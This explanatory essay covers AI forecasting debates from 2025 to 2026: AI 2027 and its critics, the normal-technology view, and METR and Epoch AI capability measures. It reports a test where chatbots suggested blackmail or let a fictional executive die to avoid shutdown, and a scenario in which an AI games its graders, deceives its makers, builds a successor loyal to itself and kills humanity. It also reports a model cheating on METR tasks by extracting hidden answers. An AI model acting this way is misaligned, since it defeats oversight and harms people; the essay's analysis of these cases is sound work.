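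At first, few people watched Drew Spartz's film about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", using a detail from deep inside Anthropic's paper, and the film reached 10 million views. The detail came from a test, which Anthropic called highly contrived, where models could let a fictional executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. The new title had some basis in the paper, but people who saw only the title would not have known that nobody had been in danger.

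Dismissing AI can sell as well as raising alarm about it. Many people are tired of hearing that AI will change everything, and some will pay a writer who regularly tells them that it won't. Every new model brings new claims for that writer to debunk. A writer who is unsure has less to offer either audience. "A knockout blow" is as dramatic a title as any of Spartz's, and it helped to get Marcus into the Guardian. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, first called their newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, a much harsher name than most of what they publish would suggest.

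Several outlets partly escape these pressures but face others. Mowshowitz gives paying subscribers nothing extra and also earns money as a consultant, at $1,000 an hour. Some of Alexander's subscribers say they pay to keep him writing, not to read the locked posts. Willison asks for $10 a month to send people a short digest instead of his much larger usual output. The Center for AI Safety and Transformer depend on donors worried about AI, and a16z's writers work for a firm that invests in it, so none of the three needs to frighten or soothe the public to stay in business, but they would find it awkward to reach conclusions their funders disliked.

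Spartz's new title is the nearest thing here to an experiment, but he tried it on one film, without a comparison group, on a site that sells advertising. The result is therefore weak evidence about what makes people subscribe to a newsletter.

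## 2025: AI 2027, its critics and its revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him about $2 million in shares, according to Industriemagazin's *OpenAI-Aussteiger Kokotajlo*. OpenAI later let him keep the shares. In October 2024 he founded the AI Futures Project, and on 3 April 2025 he published *AI 2027* with four co-authors. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they were highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare.

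### How the team built it

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time. They began with the months up to mid-2025, continued until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They say on the scenario's website that they had no particular ending in mind. The first ending they finished was bleak, so they added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises.

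They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are war games where participants play governments, AI companies and AI systems. Such a game can show that a scenario depends on a decision none of the participants would make. But the participants can rely only on their own expectations, so the games are not observations of how governments behave.

Lifland told AXRP that when they started writing, the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast of 2027. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so the scenario's dates were earlier than both medians.

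Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, built the timelines model. It estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the programming in AI research 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as people. One version extrapolated METR's time horizons to the length each forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need. The version the team preferred started from RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, and added time for skills the test leaves out. A program ran many simulations, drawing each uncertain quantity from a range, and the forecast was the spread of results.

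The team used a separate takeoff model for the period after the superhuman coder. They estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from there to superintelligence, then shortened that time according to how much they expected AI to speed up the research.

### From automated coding to two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on building AI systems that are good at AI research. In early 2026 its systems make its research on algorithms about 50% faster. In March 2027 it has hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-3, a superhuman coder, running. By September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain makes a year's progress in algorithms every week.

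Safety fails because OpenBrain trains its systems on results that look good to whoever grades them. Agent-4 learns to look good, but it comes to care more about its own goals than its instructions, and it starts designing a successor that will be loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. Employees find evidence of this, and someone leaks it to the press. By then China has stolen an earlier model and is only a couple of months behind, so stopping to investigate could mean losing the lead.

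A small committee of executives and officials has to choose whether to continue or slow down. In the race ending, they continue, and the American and Chinese AI systems strike a deal behind a sham peace treaty. Governments and armies come to depend on the new AI, which kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the government pools the country's computing power, brings in outside experts and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but as Industriemagazin points out, a handful of company and government figures then control a superintelligence, and the story leaves open how democracy would cope.

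These dates are only possible because AI speeds up its own development. The timelines model measured the remaining work in months at the 2024 pace. It let the speed of research on algorithms rise steadily from about 1.1 times that pace to a much higher figure on arrival at the superhuman coder. The modellers then averaged this speed with 1, to represent growth in computing power, which they did not expect AI to accelerate. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 48 months of work remain and that research on algorithms ends up five times as fast:

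| Portion of the work | Speed of research on algorithms | Speed after averaging | Calendar months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 1.3 | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| Second 12 months | 1.9 | 1.5 | 8.2 |
| Third 12 months | 2.8 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Last 12 months | 4.1 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Total | | | 29.4 |

Four years of work takes less than two and a half years. If the final speed multiplier were 2 instead of 5, it would take 39 months, and if it were 10, it would take 24. The assumed multiplier matters far more after the superhuman coder arrives, when the multipliers are larger. At 50 times the 2024 pace, ten years of research takes about ten weeks. But if the experiments need scarce chips and have to run for weeks, the true multiplier might be 5, and the same research would take two years.

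### The curve that reaches infinity

The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who writes online as titotal. For titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the trouble began with the shape of a curve. Each forecaster gave roughly 40% probability to "superexponential" growth, in which every doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon started at 15 minutes and the first doubling took 4.5 months, so *n* doublings take

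4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months but never passes it. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, as this table shows (with a working year of 2,000 hours, and leaving out the research speed-up described above):

| Doublings | Time horizon | Months if each doubling is 10% faster | Months if doublings take equal time |
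|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 hours | 15.5 | 18 |
| 10 | About 6 working weeks | 29.3 | 45 |
| 16 | About 8 working years | 36.7 | 72 |
| 20 | About 130 working years | 39.5 | 90 |
| 30 | About 134,000 working years | 43.1 | 135 |
| No limit | Infinite | 45 | Never |

With an accelerating curve like this, the other assumptions hardly affect the forecast. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of six weeks, and Lifland thought it needed ten years, which is 80 times as long. The accelerating curve reaches these two thresholds less than eight months apart, while the ordinary one reaches them more than two years apart. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though its median moved to 2035.

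The forecasters had given few reasons for the 10%, and they did not vary it in the original version. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points. Both matched the past almost perfectly, but by 2030 one had become infinite and the other had reached only a few months. He also extended the equation for the research speed-up back in time, and found it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, when Jurkovic's own guess was 3% to 30%. The simulation did not use the curve the team had fitted to RE-Bench results, because the forecasters had entered their own dates instead. A graph Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model.

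Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They admitted several mistakes, including the graph, paid titotal a $500 bounty and removed one argument that supported the opposite conclusion. They kept the accelerating curve. They argued that an AI that can do a 100-year task probably needs few new skills to do a 1,000-year one, while going from one-day to ten-day tasks may require many. Nobody has data on such tasks, so a forecaster has to guess the effect or leave it out. They called the model the best available and challenged others to improve on it. Even without the accelerating curve, Lifland still got a more than 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

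Other writers responded to titotal's critique. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed its substance but argued that titotal demanded too close a match with past data and that the word "bad" in his title was unfortunate. *The practical value of flawed models* (2025) accepted most of the technical points. Its writer had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code, but still thought a flawed model could help people make decisions. However, titotal was bothered most by having seen people base life decisions on the AI 2027 model.

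Titotal was largely right about the equations. The model recorded the forecasters' judgement, so it was not independent evidence for it. Lifland had already partly allowed for this by putting his own median for a superhuman coder at 2030, when the model gave him December 2028. In July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. But titotal's criticism of the curve did not show that these systems would arrive late, and he offered no date of his own. The first year of results could not show which curve was right either, because after 12 months the accelerating curve predicts a horizon of about 115 minutes and the ordinary one about 95, a difference too small for METR's tests to detect reliably.

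### Fiction and the fear of a race

Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction and dismissed some of its conclusions as science-fiction nonsense, according to the Guardian, as cited in Antena 3's Romanian report *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. The scenario is undisputedly fiction in the sense that OpenBrain, the company it describes, does not exist, but his complaint is stronger as a criticism of how the scenario persuades. Readers tend to find a detailed story more believable than a bare claim, although it is less likely to come true. The footnotes and research supplements may have made invented events look like findings.

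The authors answer that vague claims are worse because nobody can prove them wrong. They called their task impossible, compared it with forecasting a third world war, and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios. This is a good defence of publishing dated claims, but a weaker one of including Agent-4's motives or the votes of an imaginary committee, which no reader can check.

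Another worry was that AI 2027 might encourage the race it describes. An official who reads that the winner will control the future, and that Chinese spies will steal the leading model, could decide to spend more and go faster. Kokotajlo and his co-authors meant the race ending, in which the race kills everybody, as a warning. But a reader who accepts the part about China and doubts the part about misalignment will conclude that America should race. The slowdown ending could also encourage racing, because it depends on America being far enough ahead to slow down.

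### The case for a normal technology

Later in April 2025, two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published the best-known alternative to *AI 2027*, an essay called *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to have large effects. But they think these will take decades and that people can stay in control of AI.

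They argue that forecasters often treat four steps as one: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, a few people start using them, and eventually firms, workers and laws adapt. The first step can be very fast while the others stay slow. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for about forty years, until they redesigned their buildings and the way their staff worked. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, often for good reason. When outside researchers tested a widely used program for detecting sepsis, it missed about two thirds of cases, and one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. By August 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

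They are just as doubtful about what high test scores mean. A model can pass the bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job, because the exam covers what is easy to test. They also doubt that intelligence alone brings power. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can do far more because of their tools, which now include AI. They think chance limits everyone at some tasks, so they predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

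They argue that people can control AI without giving it perfect values. Engineers already manage unreliable systems with audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. Companies that deploy AI they cannot control will usually lose money. A system that misread its instructions badly enough to seize power would probably have failed at many smaller jobs first, so nobody would have trusted it with important ones.

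Narayanan and Kapoor therefore advise governments to prepare society to withstand accidents and misuse, since governments cannot predict which will happen. They argue that email filters are a better defence against fraud than restrictions on AI models, because a marketer and a fraudster could ask a model for the same persuasive email. They also oppose limiting advanced AI to a few licensed developers, because that would concentrate power and a failure at one developer would harm everyone.

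Their argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and factories, and weakest for AI companies. The feedback loop in *AI 2027* runs almost entirely inside one company, OpenBrain, which can give its programming to a new model on the day it is ready, without asking a regulator or retraining a nation's workers. The natural reply is that AI research has slow steps too, such as long experiments, a shortage of chips and the need for someone to judge which ideas are promising. In November 2025, members of the two teams wrote a joint article and found that they agreed on more than their readers thought. Both expected AI to beat most existing benchmarks soon, and both agreed that an AI able to match experts at nearly everything, if it came within a few years, would not be a normal technology.

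High test scores and booming sales of coding tools therefore cannot decide between them. Other observations could:

| What to watch | If *AI 2027* is roughly right | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| AI research after AI writes most of the code | Several times faster within a year or two | Somewhat faster, held up by experiments and chips |
| Use of new systems in risky work | Within months, under pressure from rivals | After years of testing, with people checking |
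| National output and jobs | Sharp changes soon after AI automates research | Gradual changes over decades |
| Failures of control | More serious as systems improve, despite safeguards | Containable, as engineers learn from each one |

The speed of research should show a difference first, but it is hard to measure. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 typically said that AI made them four times as fast at coding. They had newer tools, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, as METR's participants also showed.

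### Readers, viewers and one vice president

Within a few weeks almost a million people had visited the scenario's website and 166,000 had watched the authors' interview with Dwarkesh Patel, according to the team's figures, quoted by titotal. Visitors did not necessarily read the whole scenario, which takes hours. Videos probably reached more people. By June 2025 a YouTube adaptation had millions of views, and in July 80,000 Hours released a film, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, which also drew millions.

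The most famous reader of *AI 2027* was JD Vance. Douthat (2025) interviewed him in Rome for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, a podcast episode released on 21 May, six days after the one with Kokotajlo. Vance told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", but said he had not listened to the podcast. He named neither Kokotajlo nor *AI 2027*, but nobody else fits the description.

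Later accounts vary in how much they claim. According to Antena 3, the Guardian said that Vance seemed to refer to the scenario. Axios said that he had read it. A blogger, gcoleman86 (2026), in *The OpenAI Whistleblower*, counted him among more than a million readers, but that figure counts website visits. All of these accounts are based on one remark, and nobody has reported how much of the text Vance read.

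Douthat also asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might keep going and Americans could end up enslaved to Chinese AI. He hoped that the Pope would provide moral leadership on AI. Critics of the race story had feared the kind of answer Vance gave about China, but he had been describing AI as a contest with China before *AI 2027* appeared, so little of his answer can be attributed to the scenario.

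### Later dates, then earlier ones

Over the rest of 2025 the forecasters moved their dates later. In November they added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were later. The AI Futures Project complained that journalists who covered its new model in January 2026 mistook the default output for Kokotajlo's view, when the website was showing Lifland's figures. The team has since changed the default.

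This table shows each man's median date for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. The April 2026 figures come from subtracting the shift of about a year and a half they announced.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
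| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The reversal in spring 2026 came mainly from evidence about AI programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that METR's horizons were doubling about every four months, faster than the team had assumed, and that sales of coding agents had grown rapidly. Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. A company has an automated coder when it would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he thought such a system needed from three years to one, because the latest model impressed him.

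By August 2026 the team had a simpler method, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). It uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a programmer, and assumes that the part of uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder around May 2028. If present uplift were only 1.04, which he treated as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

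The team also extrapolated from time horizons and from company revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the numbers for each method. They admitted that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results while choosing.

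Their disagreement with some sceptics has narrowed as well. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil appeared on Patel's podcast that November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance of an explosion in AI ability before 2029 that would leave AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at about 20%, and his median for full automation was 2040. Patel also wrote that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, a much stronger claim than better than even odds by the end of 2028.

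### Grading reality against the story

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They estimated a "pace of progress" for each numerical prediction. If the scenario puts a milestone six months after publication and it arrives after nine, the pace is 6/9, or about 67%. They averaged the figures within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then took the mean and the median across categories. The results ranged from 58% to 66%, which they summarised as roughly 65%.

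The choice of average affected the result considerably. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. When all 15 counted equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The authors chose the method that gave the lower figure, so it is very unlikely that they chose it to make their forecasts look better.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
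| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A valuation of $500 billion in June | Reached in October |
| Rivals three to nine months behind the leader | At most two months behind, in the authors' view |
| Agents that impress in theory but often bungle tasks | Broadly right, in the authors' view |

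Nobody outside the project chose the measures or checked the grades. Some of the true values were the authors' own estimates, because companies rarely disclose how much computation a training run uses. The worst score, 17%, was for AI's effect on the speed of research. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts, who appears to be one of the authors, wrote that this score mostly reflected a revised estimate of the starting point. They had not known about METR's trial when they wrote the scenario, and had set uplift for early 2025 too high, as the AI Futures Project also told a reader. The written predictions are harder to grade. Another reader asked how the authors could score the leading company's advantage without naming the company, and the authors conceded that some of their descriptions of AI training had already been true at publication.

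In the scenario, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power to slow, so they moved the jump to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Their second grading, in August 2026, put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Progress in programming had been rapid, but the figure is not strictly comparable with the one from the first grading, because Lifland and colleagues had removed some predictions. These were the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included a bad miss, and some predictions about computing power, which had mostly been accurate. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

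They marked the story's "Coding Automation" chapter, for early 2026, as very accurate. The next chapter did worse, because China's leaders had not merged the country's AI companies into a single project as it predicted. Their largest numerical error was in forecasting how much the public would care about AI, which had not increased in the survey they had picked. As with Kokotajlo's story of 2021, the technical predictions held up better than the social ones. Grading by a multiplier is also generous, because a forecast that is merely late gets partial credit. It cannot show whether the later steps, in which AI deceives its makers, will happen at all.

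### A plan for 2040

On 9 July 2026 the project published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Like *AI 2027*, it tells a story year by year, but the authors had the United States make only good decisions and tried to make every other country behave realistically. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo describes it as a proposal, not a prediction.

Its central event is an agreement between the United States and China, which do not trust each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how it would work. The two governments take joint control of new chips, which only a few factories can make. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use, and expect to find 98.5% of them. All these chips go to data centres that both sides inspect. Companies keep developing AI under a limit that the two governments raise together, and stop in the mid-2030s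 at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people. Guards and monitoring confine these systems while they work on alignment, and superintelligence follows in 2040.

The authors rejected a much longer delay, mainly because the agreement might collapse. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons held for a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Better algorithms would also eventually let someone build a dangerous AI on a few hidden machines. The authors estimated that a cheat with the missing 1.5% of the chips would need more than ten years to build one.

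Sceptics can object to almost every step of the plan, starting with the assumptions that a president would propose the deal and that the Chinese government would accept it. Richard Ngo, who had advised on the plan, argued that it gives too little weight to domestic politics and assumes too sudden a jump in AI ability, according to gcoleman86. The plan also pays each citizen a startling yearly dividend, which grows from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably would not listen. He also kept an estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan, and had already changed that estimate when he discussed the plan with Lawfare.

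In August the AI Futures Project published ideas for regulating American AI companies, according to its blog's list of posts. Kokotajlo testified in the Senate in September. In October the Turkish newspaper Sözcü quoted him in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* as saying that the present course carried about a 70% chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction.

Forecasters who want a law have a reason to prefer alarming forecasts, because a plan to delay superintelligence is more urgent if superintelligence is three years away than if it is thirty. The project's record gives only modest grounds for suspecting this bias. Its members published later dates throughout 2025, when earlier ones would have helped their cause. They moved the dates closer again in April 2026, while they were writing Plan A, but they gave their reasons, most of which rested on public data.

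The change is clearer in how the team presents its work. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team moved its thoughts on dividing up the galaxies out of the main text because it feared that policymakers in Washington would find them strange. An advocate has good reason to do that, but readers of *AI 2027* could at least assume that the team had included whatever it thought most likely to happen.

Since August 2026 their forecasts have been for a world in which AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The dates therefore don't depend on guesses about politics, which makes them more useful to anyone deciding whether to intervene. But if the project gets the delay it is campaigning for and no superintelligence has appeared by 2030, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the delay was the reason.

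## 2025 and 2026: capability charts become shared evidence

METR produced the eleven data points to which titotal fitted his rival curves. In March 2025 it published a chart that plots AI systems by release date and time horizon, the length of task they can complete. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the length by the same factor, the points lie close to a straight line. People who agreed about little else began to cite the chart, partly because hours of human work are easier to picture than a test score.

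### How METR makes the chart

METR first measures how long each task takes a person by paying programmers, machine-learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would be. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. Most of the tasks involve software, and a program can check the answers.

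An AI agent, meaning a model with tools for running programs and reading the results, then attempts each task six times. Staff search the runs for cheating before they settle the scores, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

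Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

OpenAI's GPT-5 makes a convenient example. In August 2025 METR gave it a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on to LessWrong readers. The first is about 5.5 times the second, or 2.45 doublings. For the formula to give 80%, β times that number of doublings must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, so β is about 0.57. The rest of the curve follows:

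| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

An employer might want a system that succeeds 99% of the time. On this curve, GPT-5 would reach that rate only for tasks of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

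The percentages are averages over different tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which of these groups a task belonged to could predict GPT-5's success much better than they could from the curve.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, but it is also easy to mistake for the time an AI system can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. The people METR pays are new to each project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer. An experienced colleague might need far less time. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do a professional's daily work, much of which involves other people and has no answer that a program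 can check.

### From seven months to three

METR's first chart showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of tasks, and recalculated the trend (METR, 2026). The growth rates in the last column follow from its doubling times.

| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
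| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Revised | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | Revised | 89 days | 17 times |

Forecasters in 2026 often used a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year. At that rate, a two-hour horizon would become 16 hours after one year and 128 hours, more than three working weeks, after two. If success rates kept falling with task length as steeply as they did for GPT-5, models would reach a given horizon at 80% success about ten months after reaching it at 50%. If the trend continues, requiring a higher success rate for a job may therefore delay the date when AI is expected to be able to do it by less than a year.

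The table also shows how much the answer depends on METR's choice of tasks and on the first year a forecaster includes. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Most of the new figures were within the old margins of error. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty and so measured a slightly different trend.

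### Running out of long tasks

Even after the revision, only 31 of the 228 tasks had lengths of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The other 26 lengths were estimates. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, had a horizon of 320 minutes, but the confidence interval ran from 170 to 729. At one doubling every four months, that range covers more than eight months of progress.

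The curve can be fitted well only if the agent fails some of the tasks. If it completes nearly all of them, its curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends mostly on the curve's assumed shape. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) wrote that even the revised task set was "now nearly saturated".

On 3 March METR also corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% fall equals about six weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time, so the mistake did not create the trend.

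On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's current tasks. Readers could still conclude that the model was well ahead of earlier ones, but they could no longer tell by how much.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June by cheating in more of its runs than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic tools (METR, 2026). In one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. Its measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how many cheating attempts METR caught and how it scored them. A model that cheats may also be able to solve the task honestly, so counting every such run as a failure could understate its ability.

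METR says that it publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind. In mid-August the chart's list of updates still ended with Mythos Preview, and three other recent models had no figure. On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported new tests of public models, including diagnostics for time horizons and results from a separate statistical model. It also warned that capabilities were becoming harder to measure. Nikola Jurkovic, who had helped to build the timelines model for *AI 2027*, was one of the contributors.

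Some readers think METR's method understates progress. Like AI systems, people fail more often at longer tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an analysis of METR's data, looked for the longest tasks on which an AI system was more reliable than the people METR had paid. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, a trend that suggested human-level horizons in 2026 or 2027. Comparing AI with people is more natural than using a fixed 50% bar, but the new measure is the point where the falling success rates of AI and people cross. When the two curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either moves that point a long way. The measure also depends on how often METR's freelancers gave up, which may reflect their pay more than their skill.

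### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is broader, combining results from dozens of benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science and other subjects. No model has been tested on all of them, so an average would be unfair to models tested on the harder ones. Epoch AI instead gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's result depends on the gap between the two, following an S-shaped curve like METR's. It then finds the scores and difficulties that best fit all the results. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

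Past scores can change because Epoch AI estimates model scores and benchmark difficulty together. If a strong new model does surprisingly badly on an old benchmark, the benchmark was probably harder than it seemed, and earlier models that did well on it gain points. The changes are usually small. In September 2026, for example, Epoch AI published scores of both 166 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

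Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* used the lower figure, which put Astra two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The software engineering score may matter more than the overall lead for forecasts about AI automating its own development.

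The index has helped people extend METR's chart past the point where METR trusts it. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among models with both figures, about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch AI has measured growth of about 15 points a year since 2024, which would mean three doublings a year, the same pace that forecasters read from METR's chart. This match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both measures rely on tasks that a program can mark. It also doesn't show whether five points still correspond to one doubling for tasks longer than those METR has tested.

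### Different readings of one line

METR's chart is one of the main reasons for Scott Alexander's AGI timeline. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He argues that AI already has enough knowledge for most of these jobs but fails to stay on track during long tasks. Extending the chart's trend puts human-level performance near the early end of his range. His later dates allow for a shortage of computing power or a weakness that the tests do not reveal.

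At least two forecasters said that these trends had changed their numbers. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project cited them when it moved its dates earlier. Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, did not know in early 2025 whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says that he had corrected this by the end of 2025. He predicted an 80% horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, while most members of his forecasting panel expected three hours, which AI reached in April. Neither case isolates the effect of a chart, because the AI Futures Project also had other reasons and Todd was describing his past thinking from memory.

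Sceptics have used the chart too. When GPT-5 came out, a LessWrong reader took its 80% time horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, which showed four hours by the end of 2025. The reader doubted that any model would reach four hours that year. Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than the curve showed, although METR's revised tasks had by then raised the figures for some recent models.

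Ramez Naam, a writer and investor, raises a more serious objection by comparing the charts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how well AI does their own staff's work. At a success rate of 80%, AI could do tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an increase Naam made to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on Epoch AI's index were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam adds that the length of tasks AI could do at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

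Some of this gap arises because the organisations timed the work with different people in mind. Naam accepts that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR pays. That would leave a three- to fourfold gap, which the messiness of real work could explain. METR's own studies found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Staff may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some progress. Even so, Naam's figures are a good reason not to translate a time horizon directly into jobs or research. They are less useful for predicting when AI will do a given job, because they come from two companies and cover a few months.

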